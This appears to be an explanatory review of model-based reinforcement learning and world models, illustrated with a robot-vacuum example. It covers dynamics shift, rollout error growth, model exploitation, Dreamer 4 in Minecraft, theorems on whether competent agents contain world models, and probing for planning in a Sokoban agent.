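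A model can reconstruct images well and still miss details that matter to its task. In a robot vacuum's 64-by-64 camera image, an earring on the carpet might take up 4 pixels, about 0.1% of the image. A model could leave the earring out of every reconstruction with almost no increase in error, and the robot would then vacuum it up. Hafner and colleagues had to deal with a version of this problem, because too much pressure towards predictable representations loses fine details in tasks where single pixels matter.

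### When the environment changes

Suppose the robot has recorded 700 openings in 1,000 pushes. Damp weather then makes the doors swell, and only one push in ten works. If the robot keeps counting every push, its estimate will take another 1,000 pushes to fall from 0.7 to 0.4, which is still far too high. If it counted only the latest ten pushes, it would adjust within ten pushes, but its estimate would be unreliable when nothing had changed. With a true rate of 0.7, ten pushes produce five openings or fewer about 15% of the time.

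Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the best compromise in a simple case. If M is the size of the change, σ² is the noise in each observation, and the agent has n_o old and n_f fresh observations, the best weight for the old data is:

β* = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/n_o + σ²/n_f)

If σ² is 0.2 and the robot has 1,000 old pushes and 10 new ones, the old data should get a weight of about 5% if the success rate fell by 0.6, and 88% if it fell by only 0.05. The robot doesn't know M and has to estimate it from the same few new pushes.

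In one experiment, researchers trained a DreamerV3 agent on a simulated walking robot, changed the robot's body, and measured the agent's average score over the next 90,000 frames. One version of the agent trained on everything in its memory, another trained only on the newest 10,000 steps, and a third kept a varied sample of its past.

| Change to the robot | All data | Newest data only | Varied sample |
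|---|---|---|---|
| All motors at half strength, permanently | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor dead, permanently | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Half strength that comes and goes | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Dropping old data helped after a large permanent change but hurt when the old conditions returned or when nothing had changed. The size of the change also mattered. In a separate set of runs, dropping old data raised the score by 68 when the motors fell to 50% strength but lowered it by 154 when they fell to 60%. A smaller memory does not explain the benefit, because an agent with 10,000 steps drawn evenly from its whole past did worse than one with all the data.

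The results come from simulations with five runs per condition, and some did not hold for another algorithm, TD-MPC2. With TD-MPC2, dropping old data still hurt performance when the old conditions came back, but it made almost no difference after permanent damage.

To decide when to forget, an agent first has to notice the change. DreamerV3 already computes a suitable signal, the divergence between its prediction and its correction. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, turns this measure of surprise into an alarm. At each check, the program calculates how many standard deviations, z, the error lies above its recent average, and updates a running score:

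S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds 8. A single spike of three standard deviations raises S by 2.5, and S then falls back. If the error stays that high, S passes 8 on the fourth check.

When Yang doubled gravity in the simulation, the alarm went off within 200 to 1,000 frames in all three runs, with no false alarms beforehand. The agent then discarded all but its newest 10,000 steps. In tests where the agent discarded its data at the moment of the change, it later averaged 459 points, compared with 256 for an agent that kept everything. A third agent erased and relearned the part of its network that predicts the next latent state. It scored much lower at first but ended up at 441, close to the agent that discarded its data. With a milder increase in gravity, the agent that kept its old data recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded it reached only 716.

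Detecting a change is easier than choosing how to respond. Yang and colleagues wrote a program to choose between the two kinds of memory based on how strongly the robot's joints had responded to its commands. It detected the permanent loss of half the motors' strength one episode after it happened in all five runs, but picked the better memory in only three.

Some disturbances also pass by themselves. If the cat was leaning against the door, the robot should not conclude that doors have become harder to open. *ε-WM* (2026) describes a model that adapts to its own errors on a fast and a slow timescale, which is meant to keep a brief disturbance from spoiling a good prediction. The model had lower error than ten others on all four datasets, whether or not there had been a lasting change.

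Other systems adjust the model continuously, not only when they detect a problem. The robot in *AdaJEPA* (2026) plans a sequence of actions, takes the first one, compares the result with its prediction, makes a few small corrections to the model, and plans again. It starts each episode from the original model, so a mistaken correction can't carry over to later episodes.

An agent that has met similar changes before may not need to alter its model. Suppose the robot has learned that some doors are easy and open on 70% of pushes, while others are stiff and open on 10%. Zhu's formulation treats the kind of environment as another hidden fact to infer from the history. If the two kinds are equally common, the probability that this door is stiff is 75% after one failed push and 90% after two. The chance that the next push will work is then 16%. Plain counting, starting from 7 successes in 10 pushes,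 would give 58%. The robot can adapt this quickly only to kinds of door it already knows.

### Exploration and what an agent can learn

Sutton's Dyna agent missed a new shortcut because it kept to the path it knew. Too little variety in behaviour can also lead a model to ignore actions. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, studied models trained on expert demonstrations. An expert tends to do the same thing in the same situation, so a model can predict what happens next without using the action. Given a bad action, such models still tend to predict the expert's success.

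Bateman and colleagues measure the problem with the mutual information between action and outcome, I(A; S′ | S), which is how much knowing the action improves a prediction of the next state. If the robot pushes every closed door, the mutual information is zero, and the robot's records can't show that pushing matters. If it pushes half of them and waits at the other half, and no door opens by itself, the mutual information is about 0.49 bits. The researchers prove that the data's mutual information puts an upper limit on how much of an action's influence a model can capture.

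They then had a simulated robot arm seek out actions whose effects its data did not yet explain. Adding 500 such episodes to 3,000 expert ones let the model predict the arm's movements as well as a model trained on 300,000 expert episodes. The added episodes mostly improved predictions of the arm itself. Predictions for the block the arm was pushing matched the other model's in the main test but were worse when the arm was trying to push the block away from its goal.

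Failed attempts can supply some of the missing variety. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compares two models trained on the same 200 expert demonstrations, each with 1,000 attempts by a robot added. One model's attempts came from an early version of the robot's policy, which behaved in more varied ways, and the other's came from the final version. The model with the early attempts made smaller errors on both tasks, however far ahead it predicted.

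Random behaviour gives an agent varied experience, but in a large environment it wastes most of its steps. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for experiences that improve its model. If the reward were simply the size of the prediction error, a robot could earn it forever by watching leaves move in the wind, because it can't predict how they will move. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) instead rewards reductions in the model's total error, and uses a second network to estimate how much error will remain however long the model trains. In a small grid world with some random events, the model learned faster and became more accurate with this reward than when the agent was rewarded for raw error or for visiting unfamiliar places.

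## When does a learned model help, and when does it mislead?

A robot vacuum that has learned a model of its flat can use it to simulate several routes each time it has to choose one, or it can practise in simulation while it charges and later act on the policy it learned. An error in the model causes different problems in each case.

### Planning at the moment of decision and training in imagination

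MuZero plans with a tree search over separate moves. Motor speeds vary continuously, so robots need another method, and a common one comes from a family of agents called TD-MPC. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, describe how it works. The program tries many sequences of H actions in the world model and scores each one:

Q̂ = Σ γᵘ R(ẑᵤ, aᵤ) + γᴴ V(ẑ_H), summed over u = 0 to H − 1

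The sum covers the rewards the model predicts during the sequence, and V is a learned estimate of all the reward after that. The program then samples new sequences close to the best ones and repeats the search. The robot takes only the first action of the best sequence found, observes the result and plans again.

Planning before each action takes a lot of computation. The planner in *Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) considers 256 sequences of 8 actions, simulates each sequence 4 times and runs the search 4 times, for a total of 32,768 simulated steps per real action. An agent like DreamerV3 does its simulating during training, so it runs its policy network only once to choose each action.

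The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the model's errors also affect the two methods differently. In planning, an error affects the next action, while in imagination training it spreads into the policy and the values. Suppose the robot's model wrongly predicts that a thick rug is easy to cross. A robot that plans will get stuck, correct the model and go around the rug next time, but a policy trained on thousands of imagined crossings will keep steering the robot towards the rug until more training changes the policy.

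Neither method does better on every task. *VIGOR* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2, which plans, outperformed the Dreamer agents on DeepMind Control, a standard set of simulated control tasks. But on five tasks from that set, Tran and Yu measured an average score of 404 for DreamerV3 and 257 for TD-MPC2. On ten robot-arm tasks, TD-MPC2 did better, with a success rate of 52% compared with 24% for DreamerV3. These scores don't isolate the effect of planning, because the agents also learn their models differently, with only DreamerV3 reconstructing images.

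### Dreamer 4: learning a long task without practice

Imagination training is most attractive where real practice is slow or dangerous. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tested whether an agent could learn a long task with no real practice. The agent, Dreamer 4, learned *Minecraft* from 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, which OpenAI had recorded along with their mouse and keyboard actions. It never acted in the game before its final test. The goal was again to get a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 24,000 actions.

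The world model has two parts. The first, the tokenizer, compresses each video frame from about 690,000 colour values to about 8,000 numbers. During training, the program hides a random share of each frame, up to 90%, and the tokenizer has to reconstruct the whole frame.

The second part, the dynamics model, predicts the compressed version of each frame from the earlier frames and the actions. It learns by removing noise. The program mixes a frame's true numbers, z₁, with random noise, z₀:

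z̃ = (1 − τ) z₀ + τ z₁

The model has to recover the clean frame, z₁, at any noise level from τ = 0 (only noise) to τ near 1 (almost clean). To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes. Similar models often need 64 passes, but this one needs fewer because it also learned to make one large correction that matches the result of two smaller ones. It can generate 21 frames per second on a single chip, slightly faster than the game runs.

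Training has three phases:

1. The tokenizer and the dynamics model learn to predict the recorded video.
2. The program adds a label for the player's current task, such as mining iron ore, and trains the network to predict the player's actions and rewards as well. This produces a policy that imitates people and a reward predictor.
3. The policy practises in imagined rollouts, as DreamerV3's does, but they start from moments in the recordings. The reward predictor scores them, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation policy from phase 2.

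In phase 2, half of the recordings show players succeeding at a task. The dynamics model doesn't learn from that half, because it might come to predict success too often.

In the test, each agent played 1,000 one-hour games in new random worlds. Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of subtasks, so it didn't have to discover that a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. The table gives the percentage of games in which each agent obtained a given item. Gemma 3 is a Google vision-language model that had already been trained on a much larger collection of text and images.

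| Item | Imitation from scratch | Imitation with Gemma 3 | Imitation with the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds without any practice in the game, though in only seven of 1,000 games. The last two columns show the effect of imagination training. It made almost no difference to how often the agent made stone pickaxes, but it raised the rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to make one from 17.0 minutes to 13.3.

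The world model helped even before the agent used it to imagine anything. Agents trained by imitation from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of games, while those that started from the world model's network made one in 16.9%. Some of that gain may come from extra data, because the world model was trained on all the recordings and the from-scratch agents only on the relevant ones.

Videos of people doing things are plentiful, but few come with a record of each action. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained versions of the model on all the video while hiding most of the actions. They scored each version's predictions on a scale from 0%, for a model trained without actions, to 100%, for one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, the model reached 85% on a measure of pixel accuracy and 100% on a measure of image structure. With 10 hours, it reached 53% and 75%. In another test,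 the actions came only from the game's ordinary landscape, but the model reached 76% and 80% on the same measures in two other regions with different scenery and materials. These figures measure the accuracy of short predictions. The agent that found diamonds had learned from all the action labels.

### How small errors grow

A person can also play inside a learned model, which makes its errors easy to see. A player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's imagined *Minecraft*, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But Dreamer 4's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

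In an imagined rollout, the model bases each prediction on the previous one, so errors accumulate. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 steps are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For 16 steps, the length of DreamerV3's rollouts, it is 72%.

In practice, a model's errors are rarely independent. If the robot's model wrongly predicts that the kitchen door will open, its next predictions will show the robot moving through the kitchen when it is still outside. Other errors, such as the wrong colour for a cushion, may not affect the reward.

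Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, calculate how far a policy's predicted return can be from its true return, J:

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors in the predicted reward and the predicted next state. The three L terms are limits on how sharply the reward, the policy and the next state can change with a small change in the current state. Suppose γ is 0.9, L_r is 1 and the robot always takes the same action, so that L_π is 0. An error in the reward model is then multiplied by up to 10. An error in the predicted state is multiplied by up to about 16 if the environment halves small differences at every step (L_f = 0.5), and by up to 90 if it preserves them (L_f = 1). If small differences grow by more than about 11% per step, the formula gives no limit.

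The formula gives a worst-case limit. In 525 simulated tests, the true gap never exceeded the limit, but the limit was typically about 65 times the true gap. Timor and colleagues also show that running many rollouts averages out random noise in the rewards but does not remove systematic bias.

### How a policy exploits a model's mistakes

Choosing the option with the highest estimate favors options the model overestimates, even if its errors are random. Suppose 100 routes through the flat are each worth 5 points, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 7.5 on average, so the robot will expect about 2.5 points more than it gets. If we add a route that is worth 6 points and the model estimates it perfectly, the robot will almost always reject it for a route worth 5. With only 10 of the original routes, the average overestimate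 would be about 1.5 points, so a more thorough search can make the overestimate larger.

Training in imagination repeats this selection over many updates. If the model wrongly predicts that bumping into a certain wall uncovers dirt, the policy will learn to bump into it, and further training in the simulation won't correct the error. Researchers call this problem model exploitation.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J_T(π) be the value of policy π in the real environment and J_T′(π) its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which:

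J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

Under this definition, only the order in which the model ranks the policies matters, not the size of its errors. Suppose going to the kitchen is really worth 10 and going to the bedroom 9. A model that predicts 20 and 18 is badly wrong but harmless, because the robot still goes to the kitchen. A model that predicts 9.4 and 9.6 is much more accurate, but it leads the robot to choose the bedroom.

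The paper proves that exploitation is almost unavoidable if the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies. If a policy may use a different rule at every step, for example, a model is safe only if it ranks every pair of policies in the same order as their real values, or if it gives them all the same value and is therefore useless. The proof doesn't establish how much an agent will lose. The misranked policies might be nearly equal in value, or so poor that no agent would consider them. The paper also derives a safe planning horizon for a weaker version of the guarantee.

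Exploitation is not always visible. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum. The paper suggests that the agent's short planning horizon and its replanning at every step limited the errors.

### Keeping errors under control

The simplest remedy is to simulate only a few steps and use a value estimate for the rest. This replaces the model's errors on later steps with the value network's errors, so the best number of steps depends on which is more accurate. Evers and colleagues avoid choosing a single number by scoring each plan after one step, two steps and so on, then averaging the scores. This favours plans that look good throughout over plans that depend on a large reward at the end.

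Another remedy is to train several models, called an ensemble. Models that start from different random weights tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. The agent can average their predictions and subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

score = Q̂ − βσ̂

Suppose three models score the hallway at 8.5, 8 and 7.5, and an unexplored storeroom at 14, 9 and 4. The storeroom has the higher average, 9 against 8. If the robot subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the hallway scores 7.6 and the storeroom 4.9, so the robot takes the hallway. This penalty also discourages the robot from exploring the storeroom. Evers and colleagues apply it only when they use the planner's choices to train the policy, not when the agent acts. With the ensemble, the averaged scores and some other changes, their agent needed 57% fewer steps to match the final performance of the method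 it was based on. An ensemble does not protect against a mistake that all its models make.

Designers can also keep the policy near the data, where the model is most reliable. The penalty in Dreamer 4's third phase does this by discouraging behaviour that no human player showed. However, the agent may then miss a good strategy that the players never tried.

Designers can also require a planner to beat the existing policy by a clear margin. Tran and Yu's system simulates the best plan and the policy's own choice again with fresh rollouts, because the plan's original search score is probably too high. It follows the plan only if the predicted advantage is more than twice the normal variation in the policy's return. On three difficult robot-arm tasks, agents trained this way succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that always followed the planner and 8% for the base agent, which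 never planned. None of the agents planned during the final test, so the benefit came from better experience during training.

In *Q-Learning with World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the agent uses its model to compare possible actions but trains its policy and values only on real steps, not imagined ones. If the model is wrong, the agent takes a poor action and then learns from what really happened. Looking two steps ahead generally worked best, and considering too many actions sometimes hurt performance. For tasks with camera images, the model was a video generator with 5 billion parameters, and searching with it took so much computation that the researchers used it only while collecting experience.

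### The case for model-free methods

A model-free agent has no model to maintain and no model errors to exploit, and it can act quickly. If a fast simulator supplies unlimited experience, using less of it has little benefit. Recent model-free methods also learn more from the same experience than older ones, because they reuse stored steps many times.

This counts against learned models more than against planning. In the simulations in Rawat's survey, exact planning with a known model generally matched or beat learning from samples wherever it was feasible.

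In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared agents given equal experience. They gave each agent up to 10 million steps, with three runs per task, and recorded when it first reached a target score. The model-free agent was a deep Q-network on the first four tasks, set in small grid worlds, and PPO, a widely used method, on the others.

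| Task | Model-free | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | never | 400,000 |
| FourRooms | never | 3,100,000 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 533,333 | 3,500,000 (one run of three) |
| Memory | never | never |
| LunarLander | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 |
| LunarLander with wind | 2,566,667 | 700,000 |
| BipedalWalker | 633,333 | 2,166,667 |
| BipedalWalker Hardcore | 666,667 | 566,667 |

DreamerV3 was faster on five tasks and the model-free agents on two. On BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot learns to walk, DreamerV3 took more than three times as long to reach the target but still finished with a higher score than PPO.

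Deep Q-networks and PPO are not the most efficient model-free methods, so the table probably overstates DreamerV3's advantage. Dong and colleagues used stronger model-free methods on four robot-arm tasks that mostly reward the agent only for finishing. The model-based agents TD-MPC2 and EfficientZero V2 succeeded only on the easiest task, lifting an object, even when the researchers gave them more frequent rewards. But when the researchers added a world model to a strong model-free method and used it only to choose actions, the agent learned faster on all three tasks they tested. The world model helped on these tasks as long as the agent didn't learn from its predictions.

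### Policies written from source code

One way to avoid the errors of a learned model is to use the environment's own rules. Zhang and colleagues did this with Codex, a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Codex read the source code of a simulated environment, wrote a program to act in it, and tested and revised the program, with a budget of 1,600 practice episodes per task. The finished program acted without help from the language model and received the same observations as the other agents.

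The researchers call the source code a "readable world model". Unlike a learned model, it contains the environment's true transition function and reward rule, so it has no prediction errors.

On DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door, Codex needed 1,789 steps to reach the target and DreamerV3 needed 400,000. On FourRooms, where the agent has to find a goal in one of four connected rooms, Codex needed 3,651 steps and DreamerV3 needed 3.1 million. The written programs beat the model-free agents on 15 of 16 tasks.

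The saving in steps was much smaller for walking. Codex used 529,773 steps on BipedalWalker, compared with PPO's 633,333. DreamerV3 finished with a higher score than either. One of Codex's revisions lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 after the robot kept falling forward. A programmer can read in the source code that a key opens a door, but the equations of motion don't directly give the right threshold for taking a step.

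Tests that used only recorded data, with no practice, gave a similar result. On nine simulated locomotion datasets, the written programs averaged 59.9 points, while the best standard method averaged 80.6. On six datasets for a robotic hand, the programs averaged 17.4, half the score of simple imitation. They did much better at moving through mazes and at kitchen tasks, such as moving a kettle, where the main difficulty is knowing what to do and in what order.

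GPT-6 Astra had already learned a great deal before it received the source code, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment without the code to measure its effect. Codex received only a description of each task and its controls, with the same practice budget. Scores were higher with the source code on eight of the 16 tasks, lower on three and equal on five. On all four grid-world tasks, Codex reached 100% success with or without the code.

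Codex may have needed more practice without the source code, even though its final scores were equal, but the budget of 1,600 episodes limits that difference. A FourRooms episode lasts at most 100 steps, so Codex solved FourRooms without the code in at most 160,000 steps, less than a nineteenth of what DreamerV3 used. That much of the saving must have come from the language model's prior knowledge and its ability to learn from a few trials. Reading the code may account for the rest of the reduction, to 3,651 steps. It also made the program somewhat more efficient, averaging 28 actions per episode instead of 34, because the code revealed that each inner wall has exactly one opening.

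The source code made far more difference when Codex could not practise. On a kitchen dataset with few complete examples, programs written with the source code finished all four tasks in 92% of episodes, compared with 3% for programs written without it. The code gave the positions that the objects had to reach, which Codex could not easily work out from the recordings.

These environments are public and popular, so GPT-6 Astra's training data may have included their source code or discussions of how to solve them. The model could therefore have drawn on this material even in the condition without source code. Repeating the comparison on environments written after the model's training would separate memory from reasoning. It would also be closer to the situation of a robot vacuum, which has no source code for the flat it cleans.

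## Do agents trained without a world model acquire one anyway?

Designers don't build a predictor into a model-free agent, but training might produce one anyway. A robot vacuum that can handle every door, rug and corridor in a flat may have had to learn what its actions do, even if its designers rewarded it only for collecting dirt.

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model and that an agent can act intelligently by sensing and reacting.

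The good regulator theorem is weaker than its title suggests. As Richens and colleagues explain, it shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, one that never chooses at random. Conant and Ashby interpreted this policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state. But a policy can assign the same action to every state. A robot that never leaves its dock has a deterministic policy, but studying that policy would reveal nothing about the flat.

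### A theorem about competent agents

Richens and colleagues' own theorem, from 2025, starts from competence at many different goals. It makes these assumptions about the environment:

- It has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The transition probabilities never change.
- The agent observes the whole state.

The agent has a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen, pushing the door and returning to the dock, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must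 achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Given such an agent, an observer who knows only its policy can estimate any transition probability, P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof works by giving the agent goals that act as bets. Suppose a push opens a closed door with probability 0.7, and the robot can pull the door shut again. We offer the robot a choice:

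- turn left, then push the closed door 50 times and have it open at most k times
- turn right, then push the closed door 50 times and have it open more than k times

The turn at the start only commits the robot to one of the two outcomes. It can't affect how many pushes succeed, so the robot should commit to the more likely one. It should turn right if k is 10, because more than 10 openings are almost certain, and left if k is 45. Somewhere in between, it switches. At k = 34, the chances are 43% for left and 57% for right. At k = 35, they are 55% for left and 45% for right, so a perfect robot switches there. This gives an estimate of 35 out of 50, or 0.7. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because it may choose the less likely option only if that option's chance is at least 90% of the other's.

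Each of the 50 pushes counts as two sub-goals, the push and its result. The first turn adds one more, for a depth of 101. For a failure rate of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5, the formula gives √(0.5 / 90), so the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value.

For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the same formula gives about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. Suppose one push in 100 jams the door. The chance of no jams in 50 pushes is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, so a perfect robot would always bet on as few jams as possible, just as it would if jams never happened. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that sometimes fails, or has a limit on how long its goals are, may not have to learn about rare events.

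Longer goals can make up for frequent failures. By the formula, an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 reveals as much at depth 901 as one with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101.

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no model. If the robot's goal is for the door to be open at the next step, it has to know that pushing works better than waiting, but not whether pushing works 70% or 20% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that one can't bound any transition probability from the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind. Their proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

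### The 20-state experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. At goal depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates.

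The agents in this test were model-based, meaning that each learned a transition function from its experience and planned with it. The method was given only the resulting choices. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover an agent's model from its behaviour, but it doesn't test whether a model-free agent would acquire one.

The recovered model also contained the agent's mistakes. Deeper goals can't reveal what the agent never learned, so for agents with 500 steps of experience, raising the goal depth from 10 to 600 only reduced the average error from 0.171 to 0.155.

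### What the theorem leaves open

An agent whose policy encodes a model need not use that model to plan. An engineer could plan with a perfect model, fill an enormous table with a robot's best action for every goal and situation, and then delete the model. The robot would pass every test in the theorem by looking up its actions in the table, with no predictor and no planning.

The goals in the proof also require the knowledge that the theorem recovers. To choose well between "at most 35 openings" and "more than 35 openings", the robot has to act as if it knew how often pushing works. This makes the proof valid, but it limits what the theorem shows about ordinary agents, which nobody trains to make such choices. A deep Q-network that plays one Atari game doesn't take goals as inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

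Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This follows in the sense that any training method that produces an agent good at all these goals must also teach it the environment's dynamics. But the method itself could still be model-free, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a separate predictor is the best way to learn the dynamics.

An agent with a complete transition function may still be unable to adapt if its environment changes. Richens and colleagues compare their result with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Suppose the hallway light and the robot's charger always come on together. The transition function can predict both without specifying whether one causes the other, but the robot needs to know this to predict whether the charger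 will still come on after the owner replaces the light.

### Random policies and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first is that the agent never acts at random. An agent that tosses a coin between the two options always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing. The extended theorem therefore requires a failure rate below one half. Its guarantee is also weaker. With a failure rate of 0.1, a depth of 101 and a probability of 0.5, the limit on the error rises from 0.07 to about 0.12.

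The second assumption is that the agent sees the whole state. Cifuentes proves that the same limit holds even if the agent sees nothing useful. This is possible because the goals have no deadline. A robot with a covered camera can wander at random until it happens to push the closed door, and if it keeps wandering it will eventually make all 50 pushes. Its only real decision is the bet at the start, which requires knowing how often pushing works.

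The robot could achieve such a goal without finding out that it had. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state. If every state looks the same, an agent can achieve all of these observation-based goals perfectly and know nothing about the transitions between states. The result might also fail if the agent is penalized for taking too long. The caveat about observations matters for models of minds because a person's beliefs are a hidden part of the state. If all the robot's goals concern what its camera shows, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot has learned how its owner's beliefs change.

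Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. A goal about the number of openings in 50 pushes covers all of the roughly 10¹⁵ orders in which successes and failures could occur. A simpler bet compares one run of successes with one run of failures. If pushing works 70% of the time, a perfect robot will bet on three openings in a row (34%) over a single failure (30%), but on a single failure over four openings in a row (24%). Those two choices show that the probability of an opening is between 68% and 72%. Richens and colleagues used bets like these in their experiment. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n in the original formula.

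### Competence in pieces

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect deterministic agent without memory can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level as goals get deeper, because small shortfalls multiply. For example, a robot that achieves one sub-goal at 95% of the best possible rate will achieve 50 in a row at about 8% of the best possible rate. This undermines the idea that deep enough goals will reveal an accurate model from an agent that often fails, because its failure rate may not stay the same at that depth.

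Where an agent performs badly, its behaviour can also point to a false model. Suppose the robot reaches the bedroom only half as often as it could, because it often gives up at the thick rug. In an imaginary flat where the rug stops every robot half the time, the same behaviour would be perfect. An observer who assumed that the robot was competent would conclude that the rug is much harder to cross than it is. Lu and colleagues prove that a false model of this kind always exists for goals at which the agent does badly enough. (Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour raises a similar problem.)

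They therefore propose checking one transition at a time. The observer gives the agent goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, and accepts the recovered probability only if the agent's choices fit the true one. In a simulated test at depth 100, their limit on the error for transitions that passed was 0.0067, compared with 0.053 from the earlier formula. However, the observer must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it, so the method can audit an agent's knowledge but can't discover facts about an unfamiliar environment.

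In a 625-state maze, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door where the agent had passed the check, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. This agent, too, planned with an explicit model that it had learned from limited experience.

### How much a single goal reveals

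Most reinforcement learning agents pursue one reward function. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much such an agent's policy reveals. They consider an environment with N states and M actions, and an observer who at first considers all possible transition functions equally likely. If the observer learns which policy is optimal, the information gained about the environment is exactly:

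N log₂ M bits

An agent that chooses one of M actions in each of N states has M^N possible deterministic policies. Harwood and colleagues prove that each policy is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments. If we take an environment in which one policy is best and swap the effects of the actions the two policies choose wherever they differ, we get an environment in which the other policy is best. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/M^N of the original set. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same in every state.

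For 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits, just enough to specify the best action in each state. That is very little information compared with the environment's transition function, which has 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent can be perfect at one task and reveal almost none of its environment's dynamics, whereas an agent that is competent at the many goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem reveals nearly all of them.

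The calculation covers only perfect agents with deterministic, memoryless policies and a full view of the state. It also measures what an observer can learn from the policy. The agent may have learned more than that, and researchers have to examine its internals to find out.

### Planning inside a model-free Sokoban player

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. Playing well requires thinking ahead, because the player can't pull boxes and one pushed into the wrong corner stays there, making the level impossible.

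*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a neural network that learned to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. Training adjusted its policy and value estimates but never required it to predict the next position. One version solved 91.5% of medium-difficulty levels after a billion training steps. Networks of this type also solve more levels if researchers make them wait a few steps before the first move, possibly because they use the extra computation to plan.

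The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per layer for every square. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained such an agent and looked for two concepts in its memory:

- Will the agent step onto this square later, and from which direction?
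- Will the agent push a box off this square later, and in which direction?

For each concept, a square has one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never. The labels describe the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers could only assign them after each game had ended. They trained linear probes to predict the labels from the 32 numbers for a single square. These probes did far better than probes that read the board. Also giving the probes the memory of the surrounding squares made little difference, so the agent seems to store this information square by square.

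If we draw the decoded directions as arrows on the board, they usually form connected paths from the boxes to the targets. The paths grow gradually, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several can grow at once. In some levels, the arrows first show a short, blocked route, then change to a longer one. In others, the agent switches which box it will push to which target. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, the probes' predictions improved steadily over the 15 extra passes through the network.

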